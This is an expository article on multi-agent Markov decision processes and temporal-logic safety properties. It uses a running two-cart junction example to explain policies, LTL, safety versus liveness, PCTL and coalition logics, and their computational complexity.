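# Multi-agent Markov decision processes with temporal-logic safety properties: formulation, checking and computational cost

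## Decision processes, policies and safety: the background

A multi-agent Markov decision process is a mathematical model of several agents that act simultaneously on one shared system, where the outcome of their actions is partly random. A temporal-logic safety property is a precise statement that some forbidden event, such as a collision between two machines, never happens while the system runs. Given the model and the property, we can calculate the probability of a collision when the agents behave in a particular way, or the highest probability under any possible behavior.

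These calculations come from probabilistic model checking. Ordinary model checking automatically determines whether a finite model of a computer system's states and transitions has a property such as "two programs never hold the same lock at once". Probabilistic model checking does the same for models with random transitions. Researchers have applied it to communication protocols, networked systems and randomised distributed algorithms.

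### States, actions and transition probabilities

Most of the theory already appears in the single-agent case. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a Markov decision process as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function $\delta$ and a labelling. For a state $s$ and an action $a$ available there, $\delta(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over next states, and $\delta(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The labelling assigns each state its labels, which are the atomic facts that are true in it. At each step, an available action is chosen, and the next state is then drawn at random from $\delta(s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because this draw depends only on the current state and action.

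Take a cart that has to cross a junction. It is waiting (W), crossing (C) or done (D), and it starts in W.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| W | wait | W with probability 1 |
| W | go | C with probability 0.9, W with probability 0.1 |
| C | continue | D with probability 0.8, C with probability 0.2 |
| D | continue | D with probability 1 |

The action "continue" is included only because the definition requires at least one available action in every state, so that no run gets stuck. The only real decision is in W.

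The model assigns no probabilities to the choice between "wait" and "go". This open choice, called nondeterminism, can represent the decision of a controller being designed, in which case the best achievable value is of interest. Forejt and colleagues also use it to represent an environment with unknown behaviour, the unpredictable order in which parallel components move, and details that the modeller left out. In those cases, a cautious engineer wants the worst-case value.

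The calculation takes the numbers 0.9 and 0.8 as inputs and assumes they are correct. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a formal guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. If the real cart fails to start one time in five, results computed from 0.9 are still correct for the model but may not hold for the cart.

### Policies and the Markov chains they induce

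A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, determines how actions are chosen. Formally, it is a function $\sigma$ from the history so far, $s_0a_0s_1a_1\dots s_n$, to a probability distribution over the actions available in $s_n$. A policy is memoryless if this distribution depends only on the current state $s_n$, and history-dependent otherwise. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and randomised otherwise. The cart example can illustrate all four combinations.

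| What the cart does in W | Memory | Choice | Done within 3 steps | Ever done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | memoryless | deterministic | 0.936 | 1 |
| Always wait | memoryless | deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | memoryless | randomised | 0.63 | 1 |
| Wait once, then always go | history-dependent | deterministic | 0.72 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at the first step, then repeat that action for ever | history-dependent | randomised | 0.468 | 0.5 |

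Under a memoryless policy, the cart goes with some fixed probability $p$ whenever it is in W. If $p=0$ it never finishes, and if $p>0$ it finishes with probability 1, so no memoryless policy produces the 0.5 in the last row, but a policy with a small memory can. Forejt and colleagues define a finite-memory policy by a finite set of "modes", a rule that updates the mode after every step, and a rule that picks the action from the mode and the current state. Some policies need more than a finite set of modes. For example, if the cart goes with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, the policy has to keep track of the step number, which grows without limit. Under this policy the cart finishes with a probability of about 0.66.

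Once a policy is in place there is nothing left to choose, and what remains is a Markov chain: a purely random process in which each state has fixed probabilities for its successors. For a memoryless policy the induced chain has the same states as the decision process, and its transition probabilities are averages over the policy's choices:

$$P(s,s')=\sum_a \sigma(s)(a)\,\delta(s,a)(s').$$

With the coin toss at every step, for instance, the cart moves from W to C with probability $0.5\cdot 0+0.5\cdot 0.9=0.45$. For "always go" the matrix, with rows and columns in the order W, C, D, is

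$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9&0\\0&0.2&0.8\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the policy depends on history, the states of the induced chain are whole histories, and there are infinitely many of them. If the policy has finite memory, a finite chain is enough, where each state records both the state of the process and the policy's current mode. For example, the policy "wait once, then always go" splits the state W into two states, W before the wait and W after it.

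In a Markov chain, the probability of a finite beginning of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. Under "always go", the beginning W, W, C, D has probability $0.1\cdot0.9\cdot0.8=0.072$. The set of all infinite runs that start that way has the same probability, and a standard theorem extends these probabilities, in exactly one way, to every set built from such sets by complements and countable unions. The figure 0.936 in the table is the sum of the probabilities of three mutually exclusive beginnings: W, C, D (0.72); W, W, C, D (0.072); and W, C, C, D (0.144). For sets defined by long-run behaviour, the probability is computed as a limit. The run that stays in W forever has probability $\lim_{n\to\infty}0.1^n=0$, although no single step rules it out, and the runs that eventually reach C have total probability $\sum_{n\ge 0}0.1^n\cdot0.9=1$.

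### Temporal logic, read on one run

"Reaches C at some time" is already a temporal statement. Linear temporal logic (LTL) supplies a small vocabulary for writing such statements without ambiguity, and each of its formulas is true or false of a single infinite run. To see the operators at work, let two carts share the junction and write their states side by side, so that CW means that cart 1 is crossing while cart 2 waits. How the probabilities of the two carts combine does not matter yet. Consider the run

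WW, CW, DW, DC, DD, DD, DD, …

The labels are cross₁, cross₂, done₁ and done₂, with the obvious meanings; ¬ stands for "not" and ∧ for "and".

| Operator | Formula | Read aloud | On this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, next | X cross₁ | At the next step cart 1 is in the junction. | True: CW comes second. |
| G, always | G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) | At every step, the carts are not both in the junction. | True: CC never occurs. |
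| F, eventually | F (done₁ ∧ done₂) | At some step both carts are done. | True: DD comes fifth. |
| U, until | ¬cross₂ U done₁ | Cart 1 is done at some step, and cart 2 stays out of the junction until then. | True: cart 1 is done at DW, and cart 2 enters only afterwards. |
| W, weak until | ¬cross₂ W done₁ | Cart 2 stays out of the junction until cart 1 is done, or for ever if cart 1 never is. | True, for the same reason. |

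W denotes both a waiting cart and, by convention, the weak until operator, which always stands between two formulas. The formulas in the last two rows have different truth values on the run WW, WW, WW, …, where both carts wait forever. The until formula is false because cart 1 is never done, while the weak until formula is true.

The basic operator is until, written $\mathrm{U}$. A run satisfies $\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi$ if there is a position $k\ge 0$ such that the rest of the run from position $k$ satisfies $\psi$, and the rest of the run from every earlier position satisfies $\varphi$. The other operators are defined from until: $\mathrm{F}\,\varphi$ is $\text{true}\,\mathrm{U}\,\varphi$, $\mathrm{G}\,\varphi$ is $\neg\mathrm{F}\,\neg\varphi$, and $\varphi\,\mathrm{W}\,\psi$ is "$\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi$ or $\mathrm{G}\,\varphi$". Operators can nest because each applies to the rest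 of the run from some position. For example, F G done₁ means that from some point on cart 1 is done for good, and G (cross₁ → F done₁) means that whenever cart 1 is in the junction, it is done at some later step. Forejt and colleagues build their LTL formulas from action names instead of state labels, and they note that the checking works in much the same way.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

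"The carts are never both in the junction" is a safety property, while "both carts eventually finish" is a liveness property. In 1977 Lamport informally described a safety property as requiring that something bad does not happen, and a liveness property as requiring that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by treating a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to any run in the set. Such a beginning is usually called a bad prefix, and Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a safety property directly as one for which every violating run has a bad prefix.

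For the carts, WW, CW, CC is a bad prefix of G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂). A run that begins with it violates the property even if the carts later leave the junction unharmed and finish. The prefix is minimal, because neither WW nor WW, CW is bad. More generally, the bad prefixes of $\mathrm{G}\,p$ are exactly the finite sequences that contain a position where $p$ is false.

A liveness property is one for which every finite sequence of states can be continued so that the property holds. After a million steps of WW both carts may still set off, so no finite observation can show that "both carts eventually finish" is violated. Kupferman and Gal Vardi observe in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* that this matters to engineers, because a broken safety property has a finite counterexample that a person can inspect, while a broken liveness property has none. The continuation may be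 any sequence of states, including one the machine at hand cannot produce, so the classification depends only on the property. For example, F done₁ is a liveness property even for a cart with a dead motor, which never finishes.

A safety property cannot express the requirement that something happens eventually, with no deadline. Two carts that wait forever satisfy "never both in the junction", so any requirement that they also do something useful has to be stated separately. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety property. For example, the bad prefixes of "both carts finish within ten steps" are those in which ten steps have passed and some cart is still not done. Forejt and colleagues list termination within a fixed number of steps among their examples of safety properties.

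Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The until formula from the table, ¬cross₂ U done₁, is an example. A run in which cart 2 enters too early violates it and has a bad prefix, but a run in which both carts wait for ever violates it without having one. The formula is the conjunction of a safety property, ¬cross₂ W done₁, and a liveness property, F done₁. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is such a conjunction. Given a property $P$, let $Q$ be the set of runs that have no bad prefix for $P$. This $Q$ is a safety property and contains $P$. Let $L$ consist of $P$ together with all runs outside $Q$, so that $Q\cap L=P$. Then $L$ is a liveness property, because every finite beginning has a continuation in $L$. If some continuation lies in $P$, it also lies in $L$. If none does, the beginning is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside $Q$ and therefore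 in $L$.

Deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, a result that Kupferman and Vardi credit to Sistla. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Sistla also gave easily checked conditions. A formula is a safety formula if its negations appear only directly in front of labels and it uses no temporal operators besides G and X.

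### Probabilities of formulas

A policy $\sigma$ assigns probabilities to sets of runs. The probability of a formula $\varphi$ under $\sigma$, written $\Pr^{\sigma}(\varphi)$, is the probability of the set of runs that satisfy $\varphi$. This probability is well defined for every LTL formula.

A safety property has probability 1 under a policy exactly when no possible run violates it. Any run that violates a safety property does so after a finite beginning, and a finite beginning that can occur has positive probability, because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. This equivalence can fail for liveness properties. Under "always go", F done₁ has probability 1 even though the run in which the cart stays stuck in W forever is possible and violates it.

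Researchers combined temporal logic with probability in two ways. One was to compute the probability that a linear-time formula holds. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* traces its algorithms to work by Vardi in 1985, followed a year later by faster methods for a restricted logic from Pnueli and Zuck and from Vardi and Wolper. The other was to put the probability into the formula itself. In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas can state that a run has a given property with at least, or at most, a given probability. Their models were Markov chains, which have no nondeterministic choices. In 1995 Bianco and de Alfaro extended the logic to systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices, and gave checking algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the system. Forejt and colleagues credit both papers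 for the form of PCTL now used on Markov decision processes, where a probability bound holds in a state only if every policy meets it.

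## Writing down the multi-agent model

When several agents act on one system, the next state depends on what all of them do. The definition of a Markov decision process keeps its form, but joint states and joint actions take the place of states and actions. A multi-agent Markov decision process consists of:

- agents $1,\dots,n$;
- a finite set $S$ of joint states, with an initial state $s_0$;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set of actions, of which a non-empty subset $A_i(s)$ is available in joint state $s$;
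- a transition function $\delta$, which gives a probability distribution $\delta(s,a)$ over next joint states for every joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ with each $a_i$ in $A_i(s)$;
- a labelling of the joint states;
- a reward $r(s,a)$ that all agents share, or a separate reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each agent.

The joint state also covers the surroundings. *A Temporal Logic for Multi-Agent MDP's* (Jamroga, 2008) describes robots that rescue people from a burning house. A joint state records where each robot and person is, whether they are alive, whom each robot is carrying, and whether each part of the house is burning, damaged or intact.

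Boutilier introduced the model, without labels, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), as a cooperative game whose players share one utility function. Each agent sees the joint state, so a central planner can treat the whole team as a single agent that chooses joint actions. If the agents choose separately, they also have to coordinate. With both carts waiting, "cart 1 first" and "cart 2 first" are equally good plans, but if cart 1 follows one and cart 2 the other, both go or both wait. A convention such as "cart 1 always goes first" prevents this mismatch. The paper discusses both imposed conventions and agents that learn to coordinate.

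The labels and the formula make it possible to forbid a collision, whereas a reward can only penalize it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step until both carts are done and 2 for a collision. If both carts always go as soon as they can, they need 2.64 steps on average and collide with probability 0.85, for an expected total penalty of about 4.3. Sending cart 2 only after cart 1 is done never causes a collision, but it takes 4.72 steps on average and so has a higher total penalty. Raising the collision penalty to 3 makes the collision-free policy the better one. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty must be, but G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) forbids collisions whatever the rewards are.

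### The two-cart model in full

Let each cart move as in the single-cart table, regardless of what the other one does. The joint model is then the Cartesian product of the two cart models: a joint state is a pair of cart states, and the probabilities multiply,

$$\delta\big((s_1,s_2),(a_1,a_2)\big)(s_1',s_2')=\delta_1(s_1,a_1)(s_1')\cdot\delta_2(s_2,a_2)(s_2').$$

If both carts go from WW, both enter the junction with probability $0.9\cdot0.9=0.81$, only cart 1 enters with probability $0.9\cdot0.1=0.09$, only cart 2 enters with probability 0.09, and neither does with probability 0.01. The same multiplication fills in the rest of the table.

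| Joint state | Cart 1, cart 2 | Next joint state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| WW | wait, wait | WW 1 |
| WW | go, wait | CW 0.9, WW 0.1 |
| WW | wait, go | WC 0.9, WW 0.1 |
| WW | go, go | CC 0.81, CW 0.09, WC 0.09, WW 0.01 |
| CW | continue, wait | DW 0.8, CW 0.2 |
| CW | continue, go | DC 0.72, CC 0.18, DW 0.08, CW 0.02 |
| WC | wait, continue | WD 0.8, WC 0.2 |
| WC | go, continue | CD 0.72, CC 0.18, WD 0.08, WC 0.02 |
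| DW | continue, wait | DW 1 |
| DW | continue, go | DC 0.9, DW 0.1 |
| WD | wait, continue | WD 1 |
| WD | go, continue | CD 0.9, WD 0.1 |
| CC | continue, continue | DD 0.64, CD 0.16, DC 0.16, CC 0.04 |
| CD | continue, continue | DD 0.8, CD 0.2 |
| DC | continue, continue | DD 0.8, DC 0.2 |
| DD | continue, continue | DD 1 |

The model has 9 joint states, 16 pairs of a joint state and an available joint action, and 36 transitions with positive probability. The corresponding counts for a single cart are 3, 4 and 6, and each further cart multiplies the totals by these numbers. The initial state is WW. The label cross₁ is true in CW, CC and CD, and cross₂ is true in WC, CC and DC, so CC is the only joint state that violates the safety property. Three of the 16 pairs can lead to CC from another joint state: "both go" in WW, and "go" by the waiting cart in CW or WC.

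The row for CC is physically unrealistic because it lets two carts that have collided drive on and finish with probability 0.64. This does not affect the safety property, because a run that reaches CC already has a bad prefix. It would affect the property "both carts eventually finish", so to check that property the modeller would have to replace the row, for example with one that keeps the carts in CC.

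### Independence, synchronisation and interleaving

The product assumes two things. One is that the random outcomes of the two carts are independent. Suppose instead that both carts draw on the same power supply, and a start fails only when the supply dips, which happens in one step out of ten. Each cart still starts with probability 0.9, so measurements on single carts agree with the table, but both enter together with probability 0.9 instead of 0.81. The relative error can be much larger for rare events. If each cart enters the junction by mistake with probability 0.01, the probability that both do so in the same step is 0.0001 under independence, but can be as high as 0.01 if the mistakes have a common cause.

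The other assumption is that a cart's transition probabilities do not depend on where the other cart is. Street, Mansouri and Lacerda (2023), in a review of formal models for teams of robots, give cases where this fails: robots that share a corridor slow each other down, and a robot arm may miss its grasp more often when another robot restricts its movement. The general definition allows such effects, because $\delta$ can be any function of the joint state and joint action, but the modeller must then supply the joint probabilities. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, by Guestrin, Koller and Parr, allows limited dependence between agents. It treats the whole team as one large decision process and assumes that a dynamic Bayesian network can describe it. Such a network lists, for each state variable, the few variables and actions that its next value depends on. For the carts, one could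 make cart 2's chance of starting depend on whether cart 1 is crossing and leave everything else as it is.

Synchronisation on shared actions describes agents that have to do something together. An action shared by several components can happen only when all of them can take it in their current states, and an action that belongs to one component leaves the others' states unchanged. For example, a signal can be added that is free, held by cart 1 or held by cart 2. Cart 1 shares the action "go" with the signal, and this action can happen only when the signal is free or already held by cart 1. Cart 1 then holds the signal until it is done and frees it through a second shared action, "release". Cart 2 has its own "go" and "release", which work the same way, and the signal takes part in only one action per step. Neither cart can enter while the other is crossing, so CC is unreachable under every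 policy.

That result is correct for carts that cannot start without the signal. If a real cart can run a red light, the model has no transition for it, and the calculated collision probability is 0 because the modeller assumed it. Jamroga's definition allows the same assumption to be made less visibly. It specifies which joint actions are available, so a modeller can delete "both go" from WW while each cart keeps its own "go". This has the effect of a signal that appears nowhere in the model. It also leaves the model without a next state if the carts choose independently and pick the deleted pair, which happens with probability 1/4 when each goes with probability 1/2. The definition at the start of this section avoids both problems by listing the available actions separately for each agent.

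Component-based descriptions are common in practice. For example, the widely used PRISM modelling language describes a system as interacting components composed in parallel (Parker, 2023, *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*). Parker lists the subtleties of how components communicate and synchronise among the remaining challenges, particularly when components see only part of the state.

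Under interleaving, only one agent moves at each step, and the order is left open or follows a fixed rule. This suits programs that take turns on one processor, but for carts that move at the same time, it can hide a collision completely. Suppose both carts follow the rule "go unless the other cart is crossing". With interleaving, one cart enters first and the other sees it and waits, so the collision probability is 0 for every order of moves. In the simultaneous model, both carts see an empty junction in WW and both try to go. They collide at once with probability 0.81, and with probability 0.01 neither starts and they try again. If exactly one enters, the other waits, so the total collision probability is $0.81/0.99\approx0.82$.

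Interleaving also changes what counts as a step. Two carts that can finish in two simultaneous steps need at least four when they move one at a time, so "within ten steps" and the operator X mean different things in the two models.

With simultaneous moves, labels are checked only at the end of a step, so a collision during the step can be missed. If the modeller drops the state C and lets a successful cart jump from W straight to D, both carts can pass through the junction in the same step, from WW to DD, and no state records that they were there together. The modeller can prevent this by keeping C, or by recording the last joint action in the state so that labels can depend on that action. Street and colleagues point out that the standard model also assumes that all actions take equally long and that the robots act in lockstep. If a crossing takes anywhere from five to fifty seconds, a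 continuous-time model is more accurate.

### One team or opponents

Boutilier's agents all want the same thing. Jamroga's logic drops this assumption, and it also replaces the single objective of maximal expected reward with temporal formulas. Its atomic facts may be numbers as well as true or false. "Always" takes the lowest value along a run, "eventually" takes the highest, and a further operator M takes the average over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, then M applied to "always $p$" is the probability that $p$ always holds. For a group $B$ of agents, the operator $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ gives the value that $B$ can secure:

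$$\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle\varphi=\sup_{\sigma_B}\ \inf_{\sigma_{\text{others}}}\ \text{value of }\varphi,$$

where the policies on both sides are memoryless and may be randomised. The group chooses its best joint policy, and the remaining agents are assumed to choose the policy that hurts it most.

In Jamroga's two-agent example, the agents can together achieve an expected highest reward of 0.9. Agent 1 alone can secure 0.6 against a hostile agent 2, but only by switching to a different action. Assuming hostility can be too pessimistic, so the logic has another operator that fixes an agent's policy in advance. If agent 2 chooses its actions at random, agent 1 achieves 0.68. Jamroga later proved, in *A Temporal Logic for Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, that the logic contains the memoryless-strategy version of ATL*, a well-known logic of games without probabilities.

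If the agents have different goals, the model is a stochastic game. The states, actions and transitions can stay the same, and only the objectives change. Parker notes that some authors also use "multi-agent Markov decision process" for the game.

The choice changes the result for the two carts. Let cart 1's goal be to get across without a collision, ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) U done₁. If the carts cooperate, they achieve this with probability 1. Suppose instead that cart 2's only goal is to prevent it. Cart 2 can wait until cart 1 is crossing and then go. At each step of this attack, cart 1 gets out with probability 0.8, the carts collide with probability $0.2\cdot0.9=0.18$, and nothing changes with probability 0.02. Cart 1 therefore succeeds with probability $0.8/0.98\approx0.816$.

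Cart 2 does better if it can predict the step in which cart 1 will go, because it can then go in the same step. Cart 1 then survives only if exactly one of them starts. If only cart 1 starts, cart 2 attacks as before. If only cart 2 starts, cart 1 can wait and cross safely afterwards. This reduces cart 1's probability of success to $(0.09\cdot0.816+0.09)/0.99\approx0.165$. Cart 2 can predict every deterministic policy of cart 1 in this way. If cart 1 instead goes with probability 0.2 at each step, cart 2 gains nothing by guessing, and cart 1's probability of success returns to 0.816.

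Parker describes this difference in general terms. In a concurrent stochastic game, where the players choose simultaneously, optimal strategies may have to be randomised. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state, and deterministic memoryless strategies are enough to optimise the probability of reaching a goal. Turn-based games are simpler to solve, and they suit situations with a natural alternation, such as a robot and a human operator who respond to each other. For carts that move simultaneously, a turn-based model imposes an order that does not exist in reality, and the result depends on that order. If cart 1 has to reveal its choice first at every step, it can secure only 0.165, but if cart 2 has to reveal first, cart 1 can secure 0.816 without randomising. Parker also reports experiments that exposed deficiencies in turn-based versions of examples from robotics, computer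 security and communication protocols.

Treating the other agents as opponents is the cautious choice, because a value guaranteed against their worst behaviour also holds if they are careless or unlucky. It is the right model for an attacker, or for another owner's machines whose programs are undisclosed. It is often far too pessimistic for a fleet with a single owner. Agents can also have goals that differ without being opposite. For example, two carts may each have the goal of finishing first while sharing the goal of avoiding a crash. Parker describes methods for such cases that compute Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

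The modeller also has to decide what each agent observes. In all the models so far, every agent observes the joint state, which is realistic for a central controller with reliable communication. If observations are delayed, even a rule that works under interleaving can fail. For example, if cart 2 sees where cart 1 was one step ago, it may treat cart 1 as waiting when it is already crossing. Street and colleagues describe the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process as the usual model for such cases, with a separate set of observations for each robot. This model represents real sensors more accurately but is harder to solve.

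### Two definitions from 2026

Recent papers still differ in how much of the joint system they write down. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a labelled cooperative stochastic game, close to the definition at the start of this section. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (Wang, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a separate model for each agent and defines the joint model as the product of these models.

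| | Labelled cooperative game | Product of per-agent models |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | any function of joint state and joint action | each agent's depend only on its own state and action |
| Probabilities | one known distribution | a set of possible distributions per agent |
| Labels | facts about the joint state | a separate set of labels for each agent |
| Requirement | every possible run satisfies a safety formula | a formula holds with probability at least $p$, whichever distributions apply |
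| Goal | the highest team reward among safe policies | a policy that meets the bound |

The first definition requires every run to be safe, so it depends on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. It makes no difference whether "both go" leads to CC with probability 0.81 or 0.0001, and the model can hide a collision only if a transition is missing. Adalat and colleagues allow only policies in which each agent randomises independently, which is more restrictive than allowing any joint policy. Two carts that share one coin toss in WW, heads for cart 1 and tails for cart 2, take turns fairly and never enter together. If they toss separate coins, they can exclude "both go" in WW only if one of them never goes from there.

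Wang and colleagues need the probabilities but allow for errors in them. If each cart starts with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, "both go" leads to CC with a probability between 0.64 and 0.81, and a policy has to meet its bound for every choice in that range. They still allow only product distributions, so their model excludes the carts with the common power supply, which enter together with probability 0.9.

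They also write formulas differently, using logics in which a finite beginning of a run can establish that the formula holds. In these logics, "never both in the junction" would become "not both in the junction until both are done", which combines the safety requirement with a goal.

Separate labels are enough for a single junction, because cross₁ and cross₂ each describe one cart. They are less suitable for carts that roam a large hall, where a collision means that two carts are too close. Distance depends on both carts, and Adalat and colleagues can make it a label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can encode collision avoidance only conservatively, through labels for the region each agent is in. The formula then has to forbid two carts from being in the same region, even when they are at opposite ends of it.

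## Writing the safety property and saying which policies must meet it

The formula G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) separates the runs with a collision from the runs without one. It does not specify how probable a collision-free run must be, or which policies must meet this requirement. These two choices are independent, and they affect both the answer and how hard it is to find.

### The safety grammar

Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety formula can be expensive. Modellers can avoid the question by using a grammar that produces only safety formulas. Adalat and colleagues use the following one, where $p$ is any label:

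$$\varphi ::= \text{true}\mid\text{false}\mid p\mid\neg p\mid\varphi\wedge\varphi\mid\varphi\vee\varphi\mid\mathrm{X}\,\varphi\mid\varphi\,\mathrm{W}\,\varphi.$$

The grammar has no "eventually" and no "until". It allows negation only in front of labels, because ¬G ¬p is equivalent to F p, "eventually p". "Always" can still be expressed, since G φ is equivalent to φ W false, which requires φ to hold forever because false never holds. An implication from a label, p → φ, is written as ¬p ∨ φ.

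By induction on its length, every formula of this grammar defines a safety property. The current state is enough to detect a violated label. If a run violates φ W ψ, then φ fails at some position $k$, and ψ fails at $k$ and every earlier position. These are $k+2$ failures of shorter formulas, and by the induction hypothesis a finite prefix of the run establishes each one. The longest of these prefixes establishes them all, so it is a bad prefix. Similar arguments cover ∧, ∨ and X.

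Three requirements for the carts look like this:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The carts are never both in the junction. | G (¬cross₁ ∨ ¬cross₂) |
| Cart 2 stays out of the junction until cart 1 enters. | ¬cross₂ W cross₁ |
| Cart 1 is never in the junction at three consecutive steps. | G (¬cross₁ ∨ X ¬cross₁ ∨ X X ¬cross₁) |

The collision formula is G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) with the negation moved inwards. The priority formula, ¬cross₂ W cross₁, allows a run that begins WW, CC, because cross₂ has to be false only before the step at which cross₁ becomes true. The formula ¬cross₂ W (cross₁ ∧ ¬cross₂) excludes this run but still allows cart 2 to follow cart 1 into the junction one step later, so the collision formula remains necessary.

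### When a probability bound is needed

A policy can guarantee the three-step requirement only by keeping cart 1 out of the junction. Once the cart is in, it stays for another step with probability 0.2, so it is there at three consecutive steps with probability $0.2^2=0.04$. Every policy that sends the cart across therefore meets the requirement with probability 0.96, which satisfies the bound P≥0.95[G (¬cross₁ ∨ X ¬cross₁ ∨ X X ¬cross₁)] but would fail a bound of probability 1.

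This bound surrounds a whole LTL formula. PCTL instead attaches a bound to each temporal operator. In the version that Forejt and colleagues use, its grammar has two levels:

$$\Phi ::= \text{true}\mid p\mid\neg\Phi\mid\Phi\wedge\Phi\mid \mathrm{P}_{\bowtie q}[\psi],\qquad \psi ::= \mathrm{X}\,\Phi\mid\Phi\,\mathrm{U}^{\le k}\,\Phi\mid\Phi\,\mathrm{U}\,\Phi.$$

Here $\bowtie$ is one of ≤, <, ≥ and >, and $\mathrm{U}^{\le k}$ is "until" with a deadline of $k$ steps. A formula Φ is true or false in a state, and a formula ψ is true or false of a run. The collision requirement fits this grammar because every run either contains a collision or does not, which makes P≥0.99[G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂)] equivalent to P≤0.01[F (cross₁ ∧ cross₂)]. The three-step formula does not fit as it stands because it has several temporal operators under a single P.

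PCTL is needed when the requirement concerns the risk in the states along the way. For example,

$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}\big[\mathrm{G}\;\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.8}[\mathrm{X}\,\neg(\text{cross}_1\wedge\text{cross}_2)]\big]$$

means that the carts never reach a state where the probability of being in collision at the next step exceeds 0.2. Suppose cart 1 sets off alone and cart 2 goes as soon as cart 1 is crossing. The next-step risk never exceeds 0.18, so the Markov chain induced by this policy satisfies the formula, although the total collision probability is 0.184. If both carts go from WW, the next-step risk is 0.81 and the formula fails. An LTL formula cannot express such a limit, because its truth on a run depends only on the labels of that run and not on how likely the alternatives were.

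### Certain safety and probable safety

Adalat and colleagues require every possible run to be safe. For a safety property, this is equivalent to requiring that the property hold with probability 1. If a possible run violates the property, it has a bad prefix with positive probability, so the property holds with probability less than 1. Conversely, suppose that no possible run of a finite Markov chain violates the property. Then every violating sequence of states contains a transition of probability 0. Only countably many finite prefixes end in such a transition, and each has probability 0, so together they have probability 0 and the property holds with probability 1.

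In a finite chain, a nonzero violation probability also has a positive lower bound. Let the chain have $N$ states, and let $m$ be its smallest positive transition probability. If a forbidden state is reachable, a path without repeated states leads to it in at most $N-1$ steps, so the probability of reaching it is at least $m^{N-1}$. For the two carts under a memoryless deterministic policy, this bound is $0.01^8=10^{-16}$. A numerical solver that works to six decimals cannot distinguish such a value from 0, but a search through the possible transitions can.

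A probability bound below 1 allows some risk of violation, and this risk accumulates in a system that keeps running. If each crossing carries an independent collision risk of 0.01, the carts avoid collisions over a hundred crossings with probability $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. If they repeat the crossing forever, this probability falls to 0, so G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) cannot meet any positive bound. The modeller then has to limit the risk per crossing or over a fixed number of steps.

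### All policies, some policy, one policy or one coalition

The probability of avoiding a collision depends heavily on who controls the carts:

| Policies considered | Question | Probability of no collision |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | How bad can it get if nothing is known about the carts' decisions? | 0.15 |
| Some policy | How well can a controller of both carts do? | 1 |
| One given policy: each cart goes unless the other is crossing | How safe is this particular rule? | 0.18 |
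| Cart 1 against cart 2 | What can cart 1 secure if cart 2 tries to cause a collision? | 1 |

In standard PCTL a bound covers all policies, so negating it is not the same as reversing its inequality. In WW, P≥0.5[G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂)] is false because the worst policy achieves only 0.15, and P<0.5[…] is also false because the best policy achieves 1. In a Markov chain exactly one of them would be true. To state that some policy achieves at least 0.5, Forejt and colleagues write ¬P<0.5[…], which means that not all policies stay below 0.5. The formula ¬P≥0.5[…] means only that some policy falls below 0.5.

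Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) names a group of agents in the formula, as Jamroga's logic does, but adds a probability bound. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle^{\ge q}\psi$ is true if group $A$ can make ψ hold with probability at least $q$ whatever the other agents do. If $A$ contains every agent, the formula is true when some policy meets this bound, and if $A$ is empty, it is true when all policies do.

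Opponents make the calculation harder. For an ordinary Markov decision process, an algorithm can find the best probability of reaching a goal in polynomial time. The corresponding problem for turn-based games is in NP ∩ co-NP, as Parker reports, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. He adds that value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for every state, still scales well in practice.

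Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, propose a different coalition logic, PAMC. It attaches the probability bound to single steps and uses fixed points to extend a requirement over time. In their notation, a safety property reads

$$\nu Z.\,\big(a\wedge\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle^{\ge 0.9}Z\big).$$

The symbol ν selects the largest set $Z$ of states such that $a$ holds in every state of $Z$ and, from each one, group $A$ can ensure that the next state is also in $Z$ with probability at least 0.9. PATL cannot express this property, and PAMC cannot express everything that PATL can. The difference matters for safety because a bound of 0.9 per step guarantees only a probability of $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ of staying in $Z$ for ten steps.

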